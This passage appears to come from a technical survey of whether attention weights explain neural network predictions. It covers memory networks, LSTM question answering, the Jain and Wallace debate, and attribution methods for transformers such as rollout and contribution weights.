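Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely an LSTM's states align by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean state. The average is 1 if all the states point the same way. For LSTMs trained on the first three bAbI tasks, it was between 0.43 and 0.56, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for vectors in random directions. On several of their datasets, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the LSTM's output.

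Question answering was a partial exception. Erasing the states in order of attention, starting with the highest, changed the answers quickly. The models tended to attend to the answer word itself, and they couldn't give the answer once its state was gone. So a high weight in these models often did mark something the model needed, despite the mixing.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how evenly the input words influence each internal state in text classifiers. On a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Models that concentrated their attention on fewer states scored about the same or a little lower. The researchers conclude that attention to a few states doesn't pick out a few influential words.

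They also report that sparser attention spreads influence over more words, but their figures suggest that influence became more concentrated. The correlations between the spread of influence and the setting that controls sparsity are all negative, and they define a higher setting as sparser attention.

MemN2N keeps sentences separate in memory, because each slot's vectors contain only one sentence's words and position. It still adds the words within a sentence together, so the weight on "John moved to the hallway" doesn't show whether "John" or "hallway" mattered. Finding that out requires the word-by-word split described above. The queries at later hops do mix information from several sentences, which is the routing effect again, but the stored sentences don't change.

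### Small weights and exact zeros

A lightly attended sentence can also have a large effect, as the second sentence does in the three-sentence example. One reason is that its content vector can be long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates this with a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. It also found that some vectors with low attention in GPT-2 were much longer than others. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes the same point about transformers in general, which a later section discusses.

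Routing can also magnify a small weight. If a sentence has a weight of 0.1 at the first hop, and the inner product of its content with a matching vector at a later hop is 40, it adds 4 to that vector's match score. This multiplies the matched sentence's weight by about 55 relative to sentences whose scores stay the same.

Whether a small weight can safely be ignored depends on the sentence's content effect and the margin. The softmax gives a weight of exactly zero only to a score of minus infinity, so a printed 0.00 means a weight of less than 0.005. With a content effect of 3, such a sentence could contribute at most 0.015 per hop, which would matter only if the margin were tiny. It could matter more if its vector were unusually long. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced a replacement for the softmax that can give weights of exactly zero.

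In a network that stores sentences separately, a sentence with a weight of exactly zero at every hop can't affect the answer through memory. None of its content enters the first sum, so it can't affect the second query, and the same holds at every later hop. Matrices, gates and non-linear functions between the hops don't change this, because they add no other input from the sentence. Deleting the sentence would leave the answer unchanged, provided that the other sentences kept their position vectors.

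A zero attention weight blocks much less of a sentence's information when the encoder mixes words, because other states may carry that information. Exact zeros can still make a transformer easier to analyse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes models trained further so that most of their attention has no effect. Accounting for 90% of the measured influence took 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions than in ordinary GPT-2.

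Even in MemN2N, an attention weight of zero applies only to the sentence as written. Deleting "Mary went back to the bedroom" from the milk story should make almost no difference. But if "Mary" were changed to "John", John would have carried the milk on to the bedroom, and a network that follows the story correctly would have to attend to that slot and change its answer.

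## Can a different attention distribution give the same answer, and would that matter?

When Sandra and Daniel both go to the garden, a network asked where Sandra is could attend to either sentence and still answer "garden". Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that different attention distributions can often give the same answer, and that an attention map therefore can't show why a model gave its answer. Their paper started a long dispute, mostly about text classifiers, but they also tested question answering, where the evidence looks rather different.

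### What Jain and Wallace tested

Jain and Wallace trained question-answering models on bAbI tasks 1 to 3, with 10,000 training questions each, and on CNN articles, where the model has to supply a missing name. Most of their models use a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards, so the state for each word can hold information from the whole text. The model attends to the words once, using the question as the query, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of the word states into an answer.

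Since the models attend only once, the results can't show whether attention at a second or third hop means what it seems to mean. The models were also less accurate when a question needed several facts, with 100% accuracy on task 1 but 48% on task 2 and 62% on task 3. More than half of the attention maps from the task 2 LSTM would therefore accompany a wrong answer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different answer. They tested the first prediction with rank correlations, and the second by randomly shuffling the weights and by deliberately searching for alternative weights.

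### Do attention and gradients rank words alike?

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients. A word's gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. They held the attention weights fixed when they computed it, so it ignores any effect the word has on where the model attends. Their second comparison was with leave-one-out, which works like the deletion method in the fake-fact test but removes single words and lets the attention weights change.

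They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of all word pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.20 therefore means that, ties aside, the measures agree on 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

They also trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so that no word's state contains information about the others.

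| | CNN | bAbI 1 | bAbI 2 | bAbI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: attention and gradients | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Averaging encoder: attention and gradients | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The LSTM's attention agrees only weakly with either measure. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the encoder mixes the words.

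The averaging encoder's higher figures support that explanation, but they result partly from how the gradient is calculated. If the attention is fixed and the words don't mix, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its content on the output, so comparing attention with the gradient means comparing a number with a multiple of itself. In an LSTM, each word affects many states, so its gradient is a sum of terms with many different weights. Attention also agreed better with leave-one-out in the averaging models, by about 0.375 on average over all the datasets, and the gradient formula doesn't explain that.

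The averaging models were also much worse at answering questions. Jain and Wallace give no figures, but Mohankumar and colleagues trained a similar model, which scored 42% on task 1, 33% on task 2, 32% on task 3 and 37% on CNN. The best agreement in the table, 0.84 on task 2, therefore probably comes from a model that gets most answers wrong. MemN2N might have the advantages of both kinds of model, since it keeps the sentences separate but answers well by reading them several times. Its attention could agree with gradients better than an LSTM's does, but these experiments don't include it.

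Kendall's τ is also a poor test of whether an attention map picks out the one or two words that mattered most, which is what people usually want from it. A CNN article averages 761 tokens (words and punctuation marks). If attention put its highest weight on the single decisive word and ordered the other tokens at random, τ would be only about 0.003, because τ compares tokens in pairs and nearly all the pairs consist of two irrelevant tokens. In the task 1 stories, which average 8 tokens, the same attention would score about 0.25, close to the 0.23 that Jain and Wallace measured.

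Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from irrelevant words can reduce the agreement between attention and the other measures, but they doubt that it explains all of the disagreement. The same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed much better than either did with attention. This reply is reasonable, although they also accept that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

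Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation instead, which gives more influence to large values. In their LSTMs, attention's correlation with gradients was 0.58 on CNN and 0.56, 0.16 and 0.39 on the three bAbI tasks. When they used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, the correlations fell to 0.45 on CNN and to 0.33, 0.05 and −0.01 on bAbI. So on task 3, whether attention agrees moderately with a word's importance or not at all depends on the gradient method. Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients as the truth about a model, and these figures support that warning.

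### Searching for a distant distribution

The search for alternatives is the most famous part of the study. For each example, Jain and Wallace looked for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the output almost unchanged. If p is the original set of weights, p̃ is the alternative and ŷ is the resulting set of answer probabilities, the problem is to

maximise JSD(p̃, p), subject to TVD(ŷ(p̃), ŷ(p)) ≤ ε

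JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The limit ε on TVD was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small differences can add up over many possible answers. With a TVD of 0.05, at most five percentage points of probability move between answers, so an answer that leads by more than ten points will stay in front.

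In every dataset, the search found many examples where very different attention weights gave practically the same output, including some where the original attention was concentrated on one word. In one example, a film review, the original attention falls mainly on "waste" and the alternative attention falls mainly on "was". The model gives the same probability that the review is negative in both cases.

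The question-answering examples are less strange. One asks where Sandra is, after both she and John have travelled to the garden, and the alternative weights change the output by only 0.003. In another, about an education minister who spots a camera overlooking a shop's changing room, they change it by 0.005. In the reply discussed below, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that both alternatives select another occurrence of the correct word. The first moves from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's, and the second moves to a different mention of the minister's name.

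Whether this matters depends on what a reader has concluded from the attention map. As with Sandra and Daniel, the map can correctly show which sentence supplied most of the content without showing that the model needed that sentence. The alternative distribution also suggests that the model's last step doesn't check whose garden it is, though a reader of the map could easily have assumed that it does.

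Some alternatives exist for purely arithmetical reasons. In the CNN model, each state has at most 256 numbers (128 for each reading direction), so alternative weights must meet at most 256 conditions to reproduce the original weighted sum, plus one more because they must add up to 1. An article with 761 tokens has 761 weights, which leaves at least 504 independent ways to adjust them without changing the weighted sum. The adjustments may have to be tiny, since no weight can fall below zero, but with so many available it would be surprising if the search found nothing.

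A memory network that reads a short story leaves much less room for alternative attention weights. If it stores six sentences whose content vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), any change in the weights changes the result of the hop. The answer could still be the same, as it is with the two gardens. At an early hop, however, the changed result also enters the next query. If the first two hops in the milk story had attended to Sandra instead of John, the third would probably have retrieved Sandra's location, the bathroom. Very different weights that give the same answer should therefore be harder to find for early hops than for the last one, but testing this would take a model with more than one hop.

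### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new attention weights directly for each example, so no actual model produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

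They proposed several checks and ran them on classification tasks only. The simplest is to train the same model with equal weights on every word. If it does just as well, the learned weights added little, and finding that changing them has no effect proves little. The model did about as well with equal weights on two news datasets. On one, the F1 score (the accuracy measure described earlier, here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones.

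They also trained eight more copies of the model with different random seeds, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It was surprisingly stable on short film reviews. But when the task was to detect diabetes from patient records, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied widely from copy to copy. Finding a very different attention distribution for one of those patients is therefore not very remarkable.

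Finally, they trained a whole model to imitate the original's outputs on every example while attending elsewhere. For each example, its loss is

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(pₐ ‖ p_b)

where *a* is the new model, *b* is the original and KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. A larger λ pushes the attention further away. To find out whether the resulting weights were useful outside the model that produced them, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple model that sees each word without its context. The table shows F1 scores, with λ = 0.001 for the adversary.

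| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model with the original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
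| Simple model with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On long film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original model, even though its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention in these tasks is easy to manipulate, but they consider the effect that Jain and Wallace found for single examples greatly exaggerated.

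The best evidence for their view comes from the simple model. The original LSTM's weights improved its performance on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights made it perform worse than equal weights did on both kinds of film review. The original attention evidently favored words that are informative by themselves. The adversary probably attended to uninformative words whose states carried information from the rest of the review.

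But this doesn't tell us which model's attention is faithful. The adversary is a different model with different parameters, and its odd weights may accurately reflect which of its own states it uses. The original model's map would then be just as faithful as before. The adversary does show that we can't infer a model's attention from its answers, since two models can agree on nearly every answer and attend to different words. Models can also be trained to produce misleading attention. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Pruthi and colleagues developed a way to train models to put less weight on certain words while still demonstrably relying on them.

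### Can an adversary learn to answer questions?

Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering to future work. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method on the three bAbI tasks. The method worked for classification, but for question answering it didn't produce attention that differed from the original. This fits the idea that a question leaves fewer places where a model can usefully attend. However, Wen and colleagues report the failure in a single sentence, without the values of λ they tried or any measurements. Perhaps no model can give the same answers with different attention on these tasks, or perhaps the training failed to find one.

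Their main experiment tests whether the states with the most attention are also the most informative about the answer. They ranked each example's states by attention, pooled states of the same rank across the test set, and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the model's answers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They then correlated the ranking by attention with the ranking by mutual information. For LSTMs with the usual kind of attention, the mean correlation over all datasets was 0.92. Correlations were generally lower for question answering than for classification.

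Training new attention on a trained model's fixed states left the correlation on the bAbI tasks the same or slightly higher. Holding the attention constant and training the rest of the model around it lowered the correlation by 1.70 on task 1, 1.22 on task 2 and 0.66 on task 3, on a scale from −1 to 1. Attention therefore learns to seek out informative states in these models.

This result holds on average, so the ranking could still be wrong for many individual questions. A state can also contain information about the answer that the model gets from somewhere else.

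### What happens when the weights are shuffled?

In their second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each example's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many classified texts, the output hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. But Wiegreffe and Pinter point out in a footnote that shuffling did change the outputs considerably for the CNN questions.

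Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) focused mainly on this difference between tasks in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They trained models much like Jain and Wallace's and replaced the attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. The resulting accuracies, in percent, show how much more the models depend on attention for questions than for film reviews.

| | CNN | bAbI 1 | bAbI 2 | bAbI 3 | Film reviews |
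|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 63.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Equal weights in training and testing | 32.6 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Equal weights in testing only | 7.5 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 30.7 | 84.4 |
| Learned weights, shuffled in testing | 8.6 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 85.6 |

The second row is the fairest measure of how much the task requires attention, because its models could adapt to equal weights during training. In the last two rows, the final layer receives sums unlike those in training, which could cause some of the errors. Even in the second row, accuracy on questions drops by 31 to 48 points, compared with less than one point on film reviews. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, question answering is a much better task for studying attention than the ones they chose.

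The bAbI figures call for caution because the 95.8% accuracy on task 2 is twice what Jain and Wallace got with a similar model. Vashishth and colleagues describe the three tasks as "using one, two and three supporting statements as the context", which may mean that they removed the irrelevant sentences. If so, these models had a much easier job than MemN2N, which has to find the supporting sentences among irrelevant ones.

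The CNN results are easier to compare because both teams' models scored about 64%. On this dataset, attention in this kind of model has a rank correlation of only 0.20 with gradients, yet shuffling the attention weights removes 55 of 63 points. These findings are compatible because the model needs to put its weight in the right place, but the exact order of hundreds of small weights hardly matters. The order of the words' gradients may also reflect how the encoder mixes information across words.

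The shuffling result is also compatible with the results of the search for alternatives. A random shuffle usually moves the weight to an irrelevant word, while the search can find another mention of the right name. Most other distributions change the answer, but a few preserve it. Finding one distant alternative doesn't show how rare such alternatives are.

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by comparing attention in classifiers to a gate. Without a question, a word's score depends only on the word's own state, so attention works like a fixed gate that lets more of some states through. With a question, the score depends on both texts. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't explain much by itself, because a gate can strongly affect the output. A simpler explanation is that film reviews often contain many words that point to the same label, while the answer to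 a question may appear only once or twice.

They also showed people 100 bAbI examples with the original attention and 100 with shuffled attention, and asked whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. With the original weights, the words were relevant in 98.5% of judgements. After shuffling, the model answered correctly in only 24% of cases, compared with 84% for film reviews. The relevance judgements measure plausibility, but together with the drop in accuracy they suggest that the model also used the plausible weights. These results don't show that each of the three words was needed, because a shuffle moves all the weights at once.

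### Removing the states with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention identifies the important encoder states, whatever those states contain. This is a more modest question than whether it identifies important words. Their models classify reviews and topics, so the study has no results on question answering, but its method and its comparison of encoders are useful here.

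Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the most attended state usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in their models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of the examples kept the same decision after either removal.

They then removed one state after another until the decision changed. Removing states in order of attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many examples as the attention order did. Ranking by the weight multiplied by this gradient often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. In MemN2N's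 terms, the gradient corresponds to a sentence's content effect and the product to its direct contribution, so the answer-score formula would lead us to expect these results.

In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. MemN2N resembles these models because it doesn't mix sentences before storing them, so Serrano and Smith's doubts about attention apply to it less than to an LSTM, at least for a single hop.

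Mohankumar and colleagues used the same removal test on questions, and following the attention order changed the answers quickly. This agrees with the large losses from shuffling. But Serrano and Smith warn that almost any damage might change a model's decision if the model has many possible outputs. A quick change is therefore less impressive for a CNN question, which has many candidate names, than for a film review, which has two possible labels.

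Mohankumar and colleagues also tried to make attention a better explanation by penalising LSTMs during training when their states all pointed in similar directions. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.91 on task 1, from 0.16 to 0.70 on task 2, from 0.39 to 0.67 on task 3 and from 0.58 to 0.75 on CNN. Judges preferred the new heat maps for 99% of task 1 examples. Accuracy barely changed on tasks 1 and 2, rose from 47.7% to 50.9% on task 3 and fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on CNN. This is a promising way to build models that are easier to explain, but the new maps can't be used to explain the original models.

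### Can attention ever be a causal explanation?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued that no experiment of this kind could succeed. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, under which we explain an outcome by showing how it would change if we intervened on its causes. The intervention has to be surgical, meaning that it changes one variable while the other relevant ones stay the same. They believe this is impossible in a deep network, where attention is one part of a long chain of interdependent calculations. They conclude that attention is, by definition, not a causal explanation.

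This seems too strong. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, they left every encoder state unchanged, and only the final layer came after the change, so the intervention was very precise. With several hops, researchers can do the same by holding the later weights fixed. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation graph, the full record of which values it calculates from which others, as a complete causal graph. Researchers can therefore list every variable in the network and set any of them, which is possible in few other sciences.

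Setting the attention weights by hand is a proper way to find out what the weights do, though Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that it is a poor way to find out what the model might have attended to by itself. They object that Jain and Wallace cut the attention off from the rest of the model, and Grimsley and colleagues see their own argument as a stronger version of this objection. But an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes by design. In a medical trial, for example, researchers assign the treatment themselves so that the patients' own choices can't influence it.

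Grimsley and colleagues argue more convincingly that alternative weights that look absurd but produce the right answer may reveal a real causal connection that nobody expected, since an explanation isn't wrong just because it is unintuitive. They also worry that heat maps look causal but succeed only by giving people a sense of understanding, and urge researchers to consider other kinds of explanation, including mathematical ones. The argument about weights of exactly zero is a small example of a mathematical explanation, since it follows from MemN2N's equations alone.

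### Why not use saliency methods instead?

Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova took a more practical view in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Most researchers in the dispute seem to want to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients and deletion, are designed for this. They usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while attention describes one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could just use the gradients.

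Attention doesn't save much computation, either. It requires one forward pass through the model, while a gradient requires a forward and a backward pass. Deletion takes more computation, with one extra run for each word or sentence removed, but this is manageable for a bAbI story.

The position paper contains no experiments, so its best support for question answering is the fake-fact test, in which deletion did better than attention at every hop tested. But saliency methods have their own weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova note that removing a word can produce an unnatural text, and the model may react to the strangeness instead of the missing information. A plain list of scores also can't show that two facts matter only in combination, as the facts in the milk story seem to.

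Attention maps are also worth keeping for a model with hops because they suggest an order in which the network used the sentences, which a researcher can then test. A single saliency score for "John took the milk there" would show how much the sentence mattered overall, but not whether the network used it first to find John. Bastings and Filippova's position allows this use of attention, since they consider it perfectly legitimate to study what role attention plays inside a model.

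### How much of the dispute concerned question answering?

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the first three years of the debate and lists 28 works with their tasks and models. Only three of the 28 include question answering, including those by Vashishth and colleagues and Mohankumar and colleagues, and none is listed with a memory network. Bibal and colleagues report that the value of attention as an explanation may depend on the task. But they summarise Jain and Wallace's shuffling test as leaving predictions unchanged except in rare cases, and that summary doesn't fit the results on the CNN questions.

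For question answering, Jain and Wallace's case is strongest against reading an LSTM's attention as a ranking of words, or as the only distribution that could have produced the answer. Their critics are more convincing on whether attention matters at all, mostly because Vashishth and colleagues found that question-answering models lose much of their accuracy without it. Neither side tested the claim that made MemN2N's attention maps so appealing, that one hop finds the fact that determines where the next hop attends.

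## What takes the place of hops in a transformer, and can its attention be read the same way?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have layers instead of hops. The closest thing to a hop is one layer's attention from the token (a word or piece of a word) at which the model produces its answer. The layer compares a query from that token with the positions the token can attend to, takes a weighted sum of their contents and adds it to the token's vector, much as MemN2N adds each hop's result to its query. However, a transformer also does this at all the other tokens, uses many heads at once, and updates the contents of the positions from layer to layer.

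### A layer compared with a hop

With three hops and a memory of 50 sentences, MemN2N produces 150 attention weights per question. The standard version of BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a weight from every token to every token, including itself. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 1.44 million weights.

A transformer can also gather much of the information at tokens other than the answer token. In the milk story, MemN2N's single query has to find John first and the hallway second. In a transformer, the token "milk" in the question could attend to "John" in one layer and "hallway" in another, and the answer token could then get the result by attending to "milk". The answer token's attention would point to the question, not to either supporting fact.

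After the first layer, each position's vector mixes its own word with content from the words its token attended to. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. The original word could usually still be identified from a position's vector and was typically the largest single contributor, but its contribution shrank with every layer. They object to adding up the attention to a position over layers or heads because the position may hold a different mixture in each layer.

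A plain average of attention over heads and layers is not the counterpart of a hop map, because it loses the order of the layers, counts every head equally and misses anything that reached the answer token through another position. It can still help with the simpler question of which source a model relied on. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) averaged attention over all heads in the last third of the layers and added it up for each source, such as a passage, an image or a second of audio. It then replaced the top-ranked sources with blanks and measured how much less probable the model's own response became, compared with blanking random sources.

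Yan and colleagues chose these settings on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where the average achieved 77% to 96% of the effect of leave-one-out, which needs 16 to 41 extra runs per question. On MiniCPM-o 4.5 reading documents with pictures, the average had an effect of only 0.105, compared with 0.432 when they learned a separate weight for each head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise found for text that success with one model does not guarantee success with another.

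### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original words. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix, W, whose rows show where each token attends. A layer adds what it reads to what each position already holds, so they mix W with the identity matrix, I, which stands for each token keeping its own content:

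A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout treats these numbers as proportions and multiplies the matrices from the bottom layer up:

Ã(l) = A(l) Ã(l−1)

Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow between the answer token and each input word. The narrowest pipe on a route limits how much that route can carry.

Suppose a text has three tokens, "John", "hallway" and "?", and the model answers at "?". In the first layer, "hallway" puts 0.8 of its attention on "John" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "?" attends only to "hallway".

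| Score for each word, seen from "?" | John | hallway | ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention in layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain average of the layers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain average gives "John" a score of 0, though some of the content of "John" reached "?" through "hallway". Rollout multiplies the two steps of that route, 0.5 and 0.4, to get 0.2. Flow takes the smaller of the two, 0.4. Flow's scores add up to more than 1 because it calculates each word's maximum separately and can use the same pipe for several words.

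Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and compared the effects with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer already scored 0.69, so rollout and flow did little better than raw attention from that layer. On a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, the last-layer scores from all three methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.09 to 0.14.

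Flow is also slow because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves it out of its experiments. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) describes a different early tool, despite the similar name. It draws the strongest connections layer by layer, back from the token that BERT uses for classification. In their example of a question paired with a possible answer, the word "what" attends to the answer "jacksonvillians or jaxons" after BERT has been trained on the task. The picture helps a person explore the model, but it doesn't measure how much each connection mattered.

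Rollout has a further problem in current language models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can attend to the first, but the first can attend only to itself. If every later token puts 0.6 of its attention on the first, rollout moves 30% of the remaining score there at each layer and never moves it back. After ten layers, the first token has 97% of the score. Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias towards early tokens and suggested adjusting for how many tokens each one can attend to, but this wouldn't correct for the unusually high attention that the first token receives in many current models.

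Rollout and flow are now mainly of historical interest. Neither appears in the comparison by Yan and colleagues or in the main 2026 test of attention-based scores, described next, so it is unclear how well they would work on current models.

### Weighting by size and direction

Rollout ignores how much content each token supplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* corrects for this within a single head. If α is a token's attention weight and f(x) is its vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it, the token's score is the length of what it adds to the sum:

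‖αf(x)‖

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account, because a long vector can cancel part of the others instead of adding to them. If o is the sum, a token's contribution weight is

c = α × (‖f(x)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(x))

The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the sum and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contribution weights add up to 1 but can be negative.

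Suppose another head has the weights and lengths below, and the three vectors lie along one line, with the one for "John" pointing opposite to the other two. Their sum then has length 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

| | John | hallway | ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Length of transformed vector | 2.5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Weight times length | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution weight | −1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

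Weighting by length shows that the token with the most attention adds the least, but only the contribution weights show that "John" counts against "hallway".

To test these scores, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens by setting their value vectors to zero at every layer, then measured how much worse four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted text. If a score is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should harm prediction and removing the lowest-ranked should barely affect it. Raw attention did worst, weighting by length did better, and contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. When low-ranked tokens were removed, contribution weights also best preserved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on several tasks, including yes/no questions about a passage.

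Direction mattered more than length. Among tokens after the first in Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights, attention and length together explained 58%, and attention and direction together explained 83%. These weights still measure a token's influence on a layer's output, whereas MemN2N's content effect measures the push towards a particular answer. A token might strongly influence one layer's output in a way that later layers don't use.

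The test used can also favour some methods over others. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, criticise tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. In these tests, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20%. The first can therefore look better at identifying important words just because it leaves the model more text.

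Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, then did well when they removed the words it rated important. When they kept those words and removed the rest, no method was consistently best.

### Different weights with the same output

Even in a single head, part of the attention pattern may have no effect. Suppose a head's transformed vectors for three tokens are the single numbers 0, 1 and 5. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a sum of 1.3, and so do weights of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. Any later computation that receives only this sum will give the same result for both sets of weights.

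Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a text is long enough. The counting argument is the same as for the CNN articles, but it applies to much shorter texts in a transformer head. Each head in BERT reduces a token to a value vector of 64 numbers, so with a text of 512 tokens, the weights can change in at least 447 independent ways without changing the head's output.

How far the weights can move without changing the output depends on the vectors. If the values are 0, 1 and 5 and their weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first weight is nearly fixed, because it can't fall below 0.94. But if the second token has the 0.98, all of its weight could move to the other two, since a mixture of 0 and 5 can reproduce its value of 1. So a sharp weight is not always safer to interpret than a spread-out one.

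Many of these alternatives could never occur in practice. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes a stricter definition, which counts only weights the head could compute. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model produced.

Researchers can read the real weights directly from the model, so the proof doesn't make them uncertain either. It does mean that some differences between two attention maps may not affect the head's output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the rest effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. Effective attention can be negative, so it isn't a set of proportions.

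Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, dispute that this undermines attention as an explanation. They argue that a faithful explanation should support claims of the form "if the attention had been different, the prediction would have been different", and that this requires removing the part of the attention that makes no difference. Their "efficient attention" removes that part and keeps the total weight at 1. The aim is reasonable, and different weights that produce the same sum do have the same efficient attention.

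They call the earlier formal arguments incorrect, but their own second proposition confirms that the weights are not unique when a text is more than one token longer than the value dimension. They object mostly to inferring from this that attention explains nothing.

Naim and Asher also say they have proved that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a true set of proportions. The three-token example contradicts this. The only changes to the weights that preserve both the output and the total weight are multiples of (4, −5, 1). Removing that component from weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 leaves about 0.61, 0.47 and −0.08. These still add up to 1 and give the same output, 0.06, but one is negative.

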